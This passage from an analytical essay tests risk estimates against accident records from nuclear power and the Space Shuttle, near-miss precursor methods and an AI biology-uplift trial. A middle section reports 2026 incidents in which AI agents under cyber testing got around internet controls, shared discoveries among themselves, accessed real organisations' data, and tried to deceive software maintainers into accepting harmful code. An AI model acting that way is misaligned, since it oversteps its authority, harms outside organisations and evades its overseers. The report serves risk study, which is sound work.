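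The group also objected that the team had studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. Many of those lacked an automatic pump trip that, in a reactor the team did study, cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten. The group was less critical of subjective probabilities. It observed that racing odds are only opinions, yet over many races they agree remarkably well with the results. But bettors see the result of every race, and Lewis and colleagues asked for extra caution where the experts had no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. Most questions about AI catastrophes also concern events that experts have never experienced.

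### Three Mile Island

Six months after the review, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open and let water escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and a large part of the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk. The accident combined all three, so defenders of the study could say it had warned of this. These categories are broad, and human error could appear in almost any accident, so the study deserves only moderate credit for naming them. Naming them was more impressive because regulators were then paying them too little attention, as Lewis and colleagues had complained before the accident. By Apostolakis's standard, the risk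 assessment had served its purpose, and the people who should have used it were at fault.

The accident fit the study's estimated probability of a core melt less well. The review group had counted 659 reactor-years. Over that time, the chance of at least one core melt was about 3% at the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 15% at 1 in 4,000, the top of its range. One accident therefore favoured the top of the range over the central estimate by a factor of more than four, but it did not refute the study.

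Some specialists thought the estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too pessimistic, and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Two years after Three Mile Island, a journal article, *WASH-1400* (1981), compared the study with operating experience and found that the core-melt probability "cannot be an underestimation".

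### Counting the accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,247 years. The expected number of core melts over that time was 0.8 at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and no more than about 0.1 at a rate 12 times lower. Raju lists accidents at eight commercial reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011).

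Other people count differently, and the comparison with the study changes accordingly:

| What one counts | Accidents | One per … reactor-years | Study's 1 in 20,000 too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, every reactor | 8 | 1,906 | 10.5 |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,541 | 7.9 |
| Rose and Sweeting's estimate | about 4 | 3,704 | 5.4 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 3 | 5,082 | 3.9 |
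| Visualizing Energy's tally to 2021, Fukushima as one | 10 | about 1,900 | 10.5 |

Rose and Sweeting (2016) made their estimate after Fukushima using lists of nuclear accidents compiled by the *Guardian* and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish one. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged the core. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five accidents, depending on how one treats Fukushima.

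The study claimed to be accurate within a factor of five, but some of the factors in the last column are larger than that. Counting only the three famous accidents puts the observed frequency within the study's range, while Raju's count puts it well outside. If the true frequency had been 1 in 4,000, the study's upper limit, the chance of eight or more damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years would have been only about 4%. Counting the Fukushima reactors as one accident makes the evidence against the study much weaker, because the chance of six or more accidents would have been about 19%.

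Raju calls it incorrect to count the three Fukushima reactor accidents as one, because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total and so should contribute its own accident. That is right for estimating how many reactors will be damaged, but a government estimating how often it will face a nuclear emergency should count Fukushima once. Because the same earthquake and tsunami destroyed all three reactors, a statistical test that treats the accidents as independent overstates the certainty of its results. Rose and Sweeting discuss this problem of accidents at a shared site in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*.

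The severity of the accidents also matters. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, 50 kg of fuel melted, whereas the American reactors in the study each held about 100 tons. The study also covered only the types of water-cooled reactor then in use in the United States, which excludes Chernobyl and both French accidents. The United States has run around 100 such reactors for four decades since 1979 without another core melt. One accident in a little over 4,000 reactor-years is compatible with the study's estimate, which implies about a 20% chance of at least one in that time. It is also what one would expect if the true rate were five times the estimate. The worldwide record is stronger evidence against the study because it is longer, but much of it comes from plants that the study was not meant to describe.

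Raju himself is after a different target. Reactor manufacturers have claimed core-damage frequencies between 1 in 10 million and 7 in 10 million per reactor-year for their newer designs. Starting with no preference among possible frequencies, he calculates how probable it is, given the record, that the true frequency is as low as λ. When λ is very small, this is approximately

(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!,

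where T is the number of reactor-years and n the number of accidents. With λ at 1 in 10 million, λT is about 0.0015. Even if Fukushima counts once, so that n is 6, the result is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

The manufacturers' claims concern new reactors, but the accidents happened in old ones, so the record does not refute the claims outright. Raju replies that the conflict remains even if one assumes that safety improved exponentially. Rose and Sweeting found few or no signs that operators had learned from accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. Still, no manufacturer had claimed a frequency of 1 in 10 million for Chernobyl, so the record gives good reason to distrust such figures without directly testing them. AI risk models face the same difficulty with each new generation of systems, because the available record comes from older ones.

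Rose and Sweeting also predicted that more than one further core melt could occur within a decade. With about 450 reactors in operation, their estimated frequency gives an average of 1.2 core melts per decade. If that average is correct, a decade without any still has a probability of 30%, so even data from all the world's reactors cannot test the forecast quickly.

### Why the estimates came out low

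Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly 12 fail is 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The more backups a plant has, the larger the share of the true risk that comes from such failures, because independent failures become negligible while the shared cause remains.

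Rasmussen's team considered common causes the most uncertain part of its work, and concluded that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. One member of their group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. The worldwide record suggests he was right.

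A subtler error may also be involved. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that estimates of core damage are too optimistic because they are usually based on the assumption that if safety equipment is out of order 1% of the time, 1% of the emergencies that need it will end in core damage.

The AI risk models also multiply many steps, and a capable AI system could be a common cause of success in all of them. If AI raised each of the nine step probabilities in the ransomware baseline by a tenth of its value, the attackers' success rate would be multiplied by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. No single increase would seem alarming, and experts could easily miss them.

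### The Space Shuttle

After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, reported that estimates within NASA of the probability of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The record is therefore enough to reject the managers' estimate, and it favours 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of about 30. But exactly two losses are almost equally probable at 1 in 100 (24%) and 1 in 50 (25%), so we cannot tell from the programme's complete history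 whether the engineers' estimate was right or only half the true risk.

These calculations assume that the risk was constant, but NASA's analysts later tried to reconstruct how it had changed. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin and colleagues used the final version of NASA's risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to recalculate the risk at milestones from the first launch onwards. A later paper, *Shuttle Risk Progression – Focus on Historical Risk Increases* (2013), reports that the risk changed in steps instead of declining smoothly with experience, and that it could also rise, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin to improve performance.

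Engineers can learn a good deal about the shuttle from this exercise, but it hardly validates the model. The analysts had already built the lessons of both accidents into it, so its high risk estimates for the early flights are unsurprising. A test of prediction would use only what was known before the first launch, when nobody knew that foam from the fuel tank could break a wing.

According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), NASA's early probabilistic estimates were very pessimistic, giving missions a small chance of success, and its use of such methods grew significantly only after *Challenger*. If an organisation sets aside estimates it finds too pessimistic, the remaining ones will lean towards optimism, even if each analyst is honest. AI developers who commission risk models of their own products have an obvious reason to set aside pessimistic estimates too.

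### Only some models get this test

People remember the *Reactor Safety Study* and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 because disasters followed, which makes the history a biased sample. Suppose analysts build 100 risk models of different technologies, and each model correctly gives a 5% chance of disaster within 30 years. About five disasters will follow. Nobody will investigate the other 95 models, which were just as accurate, so a historian will examine only the five cases that ended in disaster. The historian will find that the analysts had called every disaster unlikely, and may conclude that risk models badly understate the danger.

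Counting accidents per reactor-year avoids part of this problem because it includes reactors that had no accidents, so it is better evidence than Three Mile Island alone. But researchers use nuclear power as a test case partly because it has had accidents, so even the full count may make risk models in general look more optimistic than they are. The record supports the narrower claim that when analysts say their estimate for an event that has never happened is accurate to within a factor of five, readers should assume a wider range.

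The result of a test can depend on what counts as one event, so it helps to decide this in advance. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year of one type. If a gang exploits a flaw in one popular program and encrypts the systems of 500 companies in a weekend, that could count as one attack or as 500. The risk model looks fine if it counts as one, but is wrong by a factor of about four if it counts as 500. Modellers can easily settle the rule beforehand, when nobody yet knows which side it will favour.

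### When the hazard is a person

Rasmussen's team modelled reactor accidents but left sabotage out of its total because it could find "no convincing way" to estimate how likely anyone was to attempt it. The team thought reactors would be hard to sabotage and that the consequences would be no worse than those of the accidents it had modelled. Models of AI misuse deal entirely with deliberate acts, the category that Rasmussen's team left out.

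Analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security did attempt such a calculation for biological attacks, using event trees like the nuclear engineers'. In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, criticised the analysts for treating terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities. The committee wanted models in which terrorists observe American defences and choose whatever serves their own goals. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected that fault and others.

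A small example, with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. Attackers choose target A 70% of the time and target B 30% of the time. They succeed in 30% of attacks on A and 20% of attacks on B, so 27% of all attacks succeed. The government then protects A so well that only 5% of attacks on it succeed. If attackers keep choosing targets as before, the overall success rate drops to 9.5%. But attackers who notice the change will all choose B, and the rate will drop only to 20%. This is less than half the reduction calculated from the event tree, even though all its probabilities were correct when the analysts wrote them down.

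Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox extended the objection in 2011, arguing that an attacker's choice depends on knowledge the defender's experts don't have. The probability these experts assign to an attack therefore mainly reflects their own ignorance. Attackers may also learn from the assessment. If the experts rate a target as safe and the government stops guarding it, the rating has made the target attractive.

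Defenders of risk models can reply that criminals are often predictable as a group. The extortionists Murray and colleagues describe attack thousands of companies a year for money, and analysts can observe how they change targets when one kind of victim becomes harder to rob. A modeller could estimate that response and include it, as the 2008 committee asked. But there is no comparable history of choices for estimating how someone who wants to release a pathogen would respond.

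## Near-misses as a test

Core melts are rare, but US reactors have had hundreds of near-misses, events that went part of the way to a catastrophe and then stopped. Engineers call these precursors. Typically, one safety system fails and its backup works. Analysts can collect near-misses much faster than accidents, and a near-miss gives some information about how an accident might happen, which a year without incidents does not.

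### How the nuclear regulator scores a near-miss

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 in response to the report by Lewis and colleagues. Its staff read the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong and pick out the events that came closest to damaging a core. In 2024, the initial screening removed 141 of 165 reports (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

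For the rest, staff calculate a conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. In an invented example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The core survives because the other generator starts. If that generator fails one time in 50, and operators would then fail to restore power in time in one case out of 20, the conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

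When equipment is out of order but no emergency happens, NRC staff calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a broken pump raises the yearly probability from 0.00005 to 0.0005 and stays broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the increase is 0.00045 × 0.2, or 0.00009.

To estimate how often accidents happen, an analyst can add up the conditional probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of all the near-misses and divide by the years of operation T:

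accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T.

In an invented example, a record of 400 system-years contains four near-misses, with conditional probabilities of accident of 0.01, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.02. These add up to 0.032, so the estimated accident rate is 0.032 / 400 = 0.00008 per system-year, or one accident per 12,500 system-years. Without the near-misses, an analyst would have only 400 accident-free system-years to work from, and could use the rule of three to estimate that the rate is below 0.0075. The near-miss estimate is 94 times lower than that bound.

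In this example, one of the four near-misses supplies more than 60% of the total, and the real record is similarly lopsided. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, of which 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold. Only three exceeded one in ten, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Those three add at least 0.3 to the sum, while the other 259 together can add at most 0.56, based on the number of events in each severity band. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether analysts judged a few severe events correctly.

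### What near-misses add

Researchers have studied how best to estimate an accident rate from near-misses, for example in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data* (Bier, 1993), and have proposed several formulas. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, compared some of them by simulation, which lets the researcher set the true accident rate and see how far each formula misses it. Bier and Yi say that near-misses can help produce accurate estimates when accidents are too few to estimate the rate by counting them.

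The invented case shows why. Suppose the true rate is 0.00008 accidents per system-year, near-misses happen once per 100 system-years, and 0.8% of them become accidents (the average of the four conditional probabilities above). An analyst who counts only accidents over 400 system-years will find none about 97% of the time and estimate a rate of zero. In most of the remaining cases, the analyst will find one accident and estimate a rate about 30 times too high. An analyst who counts near-misses will find between two and six about 80% of the time. Multiplying that count by 0.8% and dividing by 400 gives a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true one.

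Engineers have also used the approach outside nuclear power. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applies it to offshore drilling, with the Deepwater Horizon accident as its example.

### The circularity

This accuracy depends on knowing the 0.8%, and a number like that usually comes from a risk model. NRC staff, for example, calculate the conditional probability by "mapping failures observed during the event onto accident sequences in risk models" (NRC 1999). This is a reasonable way to rank events by seriousness, but an analyst who compares the resulting accident rate with the risk model's own rate is partly comparing the model with itself.

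Comparing a risk model's accident rate with one calculated from recorded near-misses won't reveal an error in the chance that a near-miss becomes an accident if both calculations use the same estimate of that chance. Suppose a model predicts one near-miss per 100 system-years and gives each a 0.8% chance of becoming an accident. Its accident rate is 0.01 × 0.008, or 0.00008 per system-year. If the record shows four near-misses in 400 system-years, applying the same 0.8% gives the same accident rate. But if the last safety system is much less reliable than the modellers thought, and 8% of near-misses become accidents, the true rate is 0.0008, ten times the estimate.

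This comparison tests only the model's predictions about the number and kind of near-misses. If the risk model had predicted one near-miss in 400 system-years, the chance of seeing four or more would have been about 2%, and the analyst would have good reason to doubt the model. If every path in the model began with a pump failure and the near-misses began with fires, the modellers must have left something out. Analysts can also check the model's intermediate stages. If the model implies that one in ten mild near-misses becomes severe, and 30 out of 100 do, that part of the model is wrong.

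Near-misses that end harmlessly provide some evidence about the last stage, but very slowly. By the rule of three, it would take 375 near-misses without an accident to be 95% confident that no more than 0.8% of near-misses become accidents. At one near-miss per 100 system-years, that is 37,500 system-years, the same time it would take to establish the accident rate from accident-free years alone. Counting near-misses therefore saves time only if the probability that a near-miss becomes an accident is already known from another source. Engineers can estimate part of that probability from evidence outside the risk model, for example by starting a backup generator a thousand times in tests.

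The sum can also count the same danger twice. If staff score a broken generator as one near-miss and a power cut during the breakdown as another, both scores include the chance that the two together would damage the core.

### AI agents that reached real systems

Jackson and colleagues say that near-misses which might stand in for AI catastrophes "are not well documented". In the summer of 2026, two developers and a government institute published detailed accounts of some possible examples. All happened during tests of hacking ability and involved AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Nobody had told the agents to attack the organisations they reached.

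In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared what they had learned with one another and obtained a limited amount of private data. Many of them were looking for help with a test called ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

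OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests.

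The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven AI models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The worst was an attempt to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting harmful code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

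More cases followed. In September, OpenAI apologised to Australia after its agents accessed four government websites (iAfrica, *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*). In October, India's cyber agency announced that AI providers had told it that agents under test had read business records at several Indian organisations (Aryan, *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*). An unnamed official quoted in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* said the agents were OpenAI's and Anthropic's and that the damage was relatively limited.

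### From incidents to a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. AISI's report gives both: ten incidents in 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions would probably lie between about 4% and 15%.

The 19 actions were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, and AISI tested it in 43. Its rate is 21% if each of the nine runs counts separately, but closer to one in 43, or 2%, if one agent's behaviour prompted all the rest.

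Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's, although Mythos 5 appears in both sets. The two organisations measured different things. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, in runs that covered many tests and several generations of models.

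The denominator changed within weeks. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. By then the company had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, compared with one in 47,000 for the original three in 141,006. But the smaller rate isn't a better estimate just because it rests on more transcripts. If an agent can't reach the internet during a run, that run can't produce this kind of near-miss, so including it is like counting the years when a reactor is switched off towards its accident rate.

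Even a complete list of runs would not give a usable rate for the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents pooled their discoveries, so the intrusion is one event no matter how many took part. The right denominator would be the number of comparable test campaigns, including those that ended without an incident, and the 898 tasks in ExploitGym do not provide that number.

Even if researchers agreed on a rate, the precursor method would still need the conditional probability that such a run ends in a catastrophe. The NRC's analysts can estimate this for a reactor because the plant's design shows which safety systems remain. Nobody has a comparable plan showing what would stop an agent's deception of a software maintainer from leading to, say, a regional power cut. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 for each of AISI's ten runs and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. If such runs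 occurred at the rate AISI found, a million runs a year would lead to about eight catastrophes a year on the first estimate and one every 120 years on the second. AISI's count can't settle the disagreement because both experts accept it.

The kind of near-miss is more informative. All nine SaferAI risk models begin with a human attacker, but in these incidents the agents chose the outside targets themselves. AISI concludes that harm may also come from capable agents that exceed their authority while developers are testing them. SaferAI never claimed that its models cover this, so the incidents do not show the models to be wrong, only that a total for human misuse leaves out at least one way AI systems reach other people's computers.

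### Tests run without safeguards

AISI switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI also ran its tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's models had their usual safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring used on the public versions. The incidents therefore give no direct estimate of how often a released product would do the same.

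AISI's rate would fall from 8.2% of runs to about 0.8% if safeguards stopped 90% of such behaviour, and to about one run in 12,000 if they stopped 99.9%. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what it found, but that is a developer's judgement about a few known cases. A risk model needs the share of all such attempts that safeguards stop, including attempts nobody has seen yet.

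For some purposes, though, the test conditions are the relevant ones. Developers test new systems with reduced safeguards before release, so the incidents are fairly direct evidence about the danger of testing. The SaferAI models assume that attackers have AI with no working safeguards, and the incidents match that assumption more closely than ordinary use does.

### Whether near-misses and catastrophes share their causes

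A count of near-misses helps predict catastrophes only if the two arise in the same way. Anthropic regards its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the agents had been told they had no internet access and mostly assumed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. If that is right, the incidents mostly measure how often people misconfigure tests. Better configuration would make such incidents rarer but would not change the risk from, for example, a deliberate attack on a power grid.

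AISI's evidence fits this explanation less well, because in some runs agents went outside the exercise even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. In other runs, misconfigured tasks did lead agents to conclude wrongly that there was no legitimate solution. Anthropic's models also differed in how they reacted to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

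The causes also change quickly. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and is adding live monitoring, so its 8.2% applies to a set-up it no longer intends to use. The NRC can add up near-misses over decades because reactors and procedures change slowly, but AI testers' earlier counts go out of date as they rightly fix the cause of each incident.

### Who reports, and who notices

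US nuclear plants must by law report events, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began. The closest equivalent for AI agents is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, where its staff chose the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

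Anthropic may publish more than other companies, so this doesn't show that its agents misbehave most. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught. If a quarter of near-misses are recorded, the estimated accident rate is four times too low. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the share is a quarter or a hundredth.

The victims are not much help either, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed the intrusion, nor had any of the Indian organisations. iAfrica points out that governments depended on the companies to come forward in both countries' cases and in Anthropic's. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the day AISI published its report.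 A graph of incidents by date of disclosure would show a surge that summer, partly because people were looking. Anthropic's cases went back to January but surfaced only after OpenAI's announcement.

Even an outside investigation may cover only part of an incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others, and includes unauthorised internet access later that month. Estimating how often such behaviour starts and then stops requires information about the weeks before the intrusion as much as about the intrusion itself.

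### When a near-miss reassures people

Near-misses can also mislead the people who use them. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but told only one about earlier near-misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

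The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Newswise describes research on floods and hurricanes, by the same researchers and a colleague, in which both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions against the next threat after a near-miss.

A run of near-misses without an accident justifies some confidence in the last safety barrier, but the overall risk can still be higher than previously thought. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the barrier fails in one in ten near-misses or one in a hundred. Ten near-misses without an accident favour the lower failure rate by a factor of 2.6, so the average estimate falls from 5.5% to 3.5%. But if this person had expected only one near-miss in that time, near-misses are ten times as frequent as they thought, and the expected number of accidents over the same length of time rises from 0.055 to 0.35. People who feel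 safer after such a run overlook how often the barrier was needed.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost happened. According to an article published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, the same near-miss can look "resilient", because someone did a good job of preventing the accident, or "vulnerable", because luck prevented it. The refusal of the harmful code in AISI's case could be seen either way. AISI leans towards "vulnerable", since in several cases the outcome depended on a person's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

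AISI also admits to a form of the error. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. OpenAI's case is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environments. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. This looks like the complacency that Dillon and Tinsley describe, but poor communication would also explain it, since OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know what another team had seen in May.

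These reactions can also affect the inputs of a risk model. A research summary on PreventionWeb reports that people judge the same facts about a hazard's cost and probability differently depending on which near-misses they have experienced. When asked for the probability of an AI-assisted attack, security specialists who helped contain the incidents of 2026 may give a different answer from those who read that no serious harm resulted.

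## Testing single steps, and the people who estimate them

Many inputs to a risk model concern things that researchers can observe without a catastrophe. They can test whether AI helps novices through a laboratory procedure by having some novices try the procedure with AI. They can also test how well experts predict such results by asking for their predictions beforehand.

A randomised trial assigns the AI by chance, so the two groups differ in talent and motivation only by luck, which statisticians can allow for. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of two. Risk models use both forms, and a trial can rule out an estimate in one form without ruling it out in the other.

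### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random also got AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

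The main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is wide because so few people finished the sequence. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

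Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They decided on this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a registered result, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

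Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI may have helped people get further without helping many more of them finish within eight weeks.

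### Which inputs the trial rules out

The pooled interval is hard to reconcile with a risk model in which mid-2025 AI made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. It is consistent with a slight hindrance, no effect or a doubling of their chances. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, expresses only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

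The main result alone supports a similar conclusion. With the unassisted success rate set to whatever value fits best, the nine successes favour no uplift over a fivefold uplift by a factor of about 40, but favour it over a doubling by a factor of only 2.6. Even the smaller factor is much stronger evidence than ten years without a catastrophe could provide.

Some risk models need the uplift in percentage points. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) converts test results into estimates of the risk of an attack. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti estimates, for example, how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI let a further 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the uplift between about −10 and +7 percentage points,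 so an increase of ten points on this sequence was unlikely in the summer of 2025. This is consistent with Righetti's estimate, which is conditional, but it suggests that AI had not yet met the condition, at least for novices with eight weeks to work.

A modeller could also misuse the figure of 1.4 by compounding it across three core tasks, which gives 2.9. The same statistical model puts the uplift for the core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The single-task figure does not simply compound, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and AI may help with some tasks and not with others.

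Testing one step in the middle of a sequence is even harder. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 novices to work with AI and 100 to work without it. Without AI, 40 able people reach the last step and 20 of them succeed. With AI, 40 similar people do just as well, and 20 weaker people also reach the last step, where two of them succeed. AI raises the total number of successes from 20 to 22, but the success rate at the last step falls from 50% to 37%. The rate falls because AI helped weaker people reach that step, and randomly assigning the AI does not make the people who get that far comparable.

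Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arose because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. It matters for any risk model that, like the ransomware baseline, gives each step a probability conditional on the steps before it. To test such a probability properly, researchers would have to recruit new people for each step and give them all the finished result of the previous step.

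### How far the result travels

Participants used the AI systems available between June and August 2025, and did not get GPT-5 until the seventh week, counting from the start of their training. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says that four new leading systems came out while it was running. The researcher estimates that the trial cost $1.9m and occupied four people for more than a year, and proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the systems of 2026, so the best evidence on this input is more than a year old.

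The result may also understate what AI could do for an attacker. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. A determined attacker might use the AI better, or might already have some training. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the effect of AI on those steps is unknown. METR considers it an open question whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory, and expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

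There is no equivalent check yet on the ransomware estimates, only the plan by Murray and colleagues to register predictions for cyber trials.

### What forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues did collect predictions for the biology trial before its results were in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts from 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts and the success rates that the trial's planners assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

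| | Without AI | With AI | Implied factor | Implied change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | +21.6 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | +15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | +10 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |

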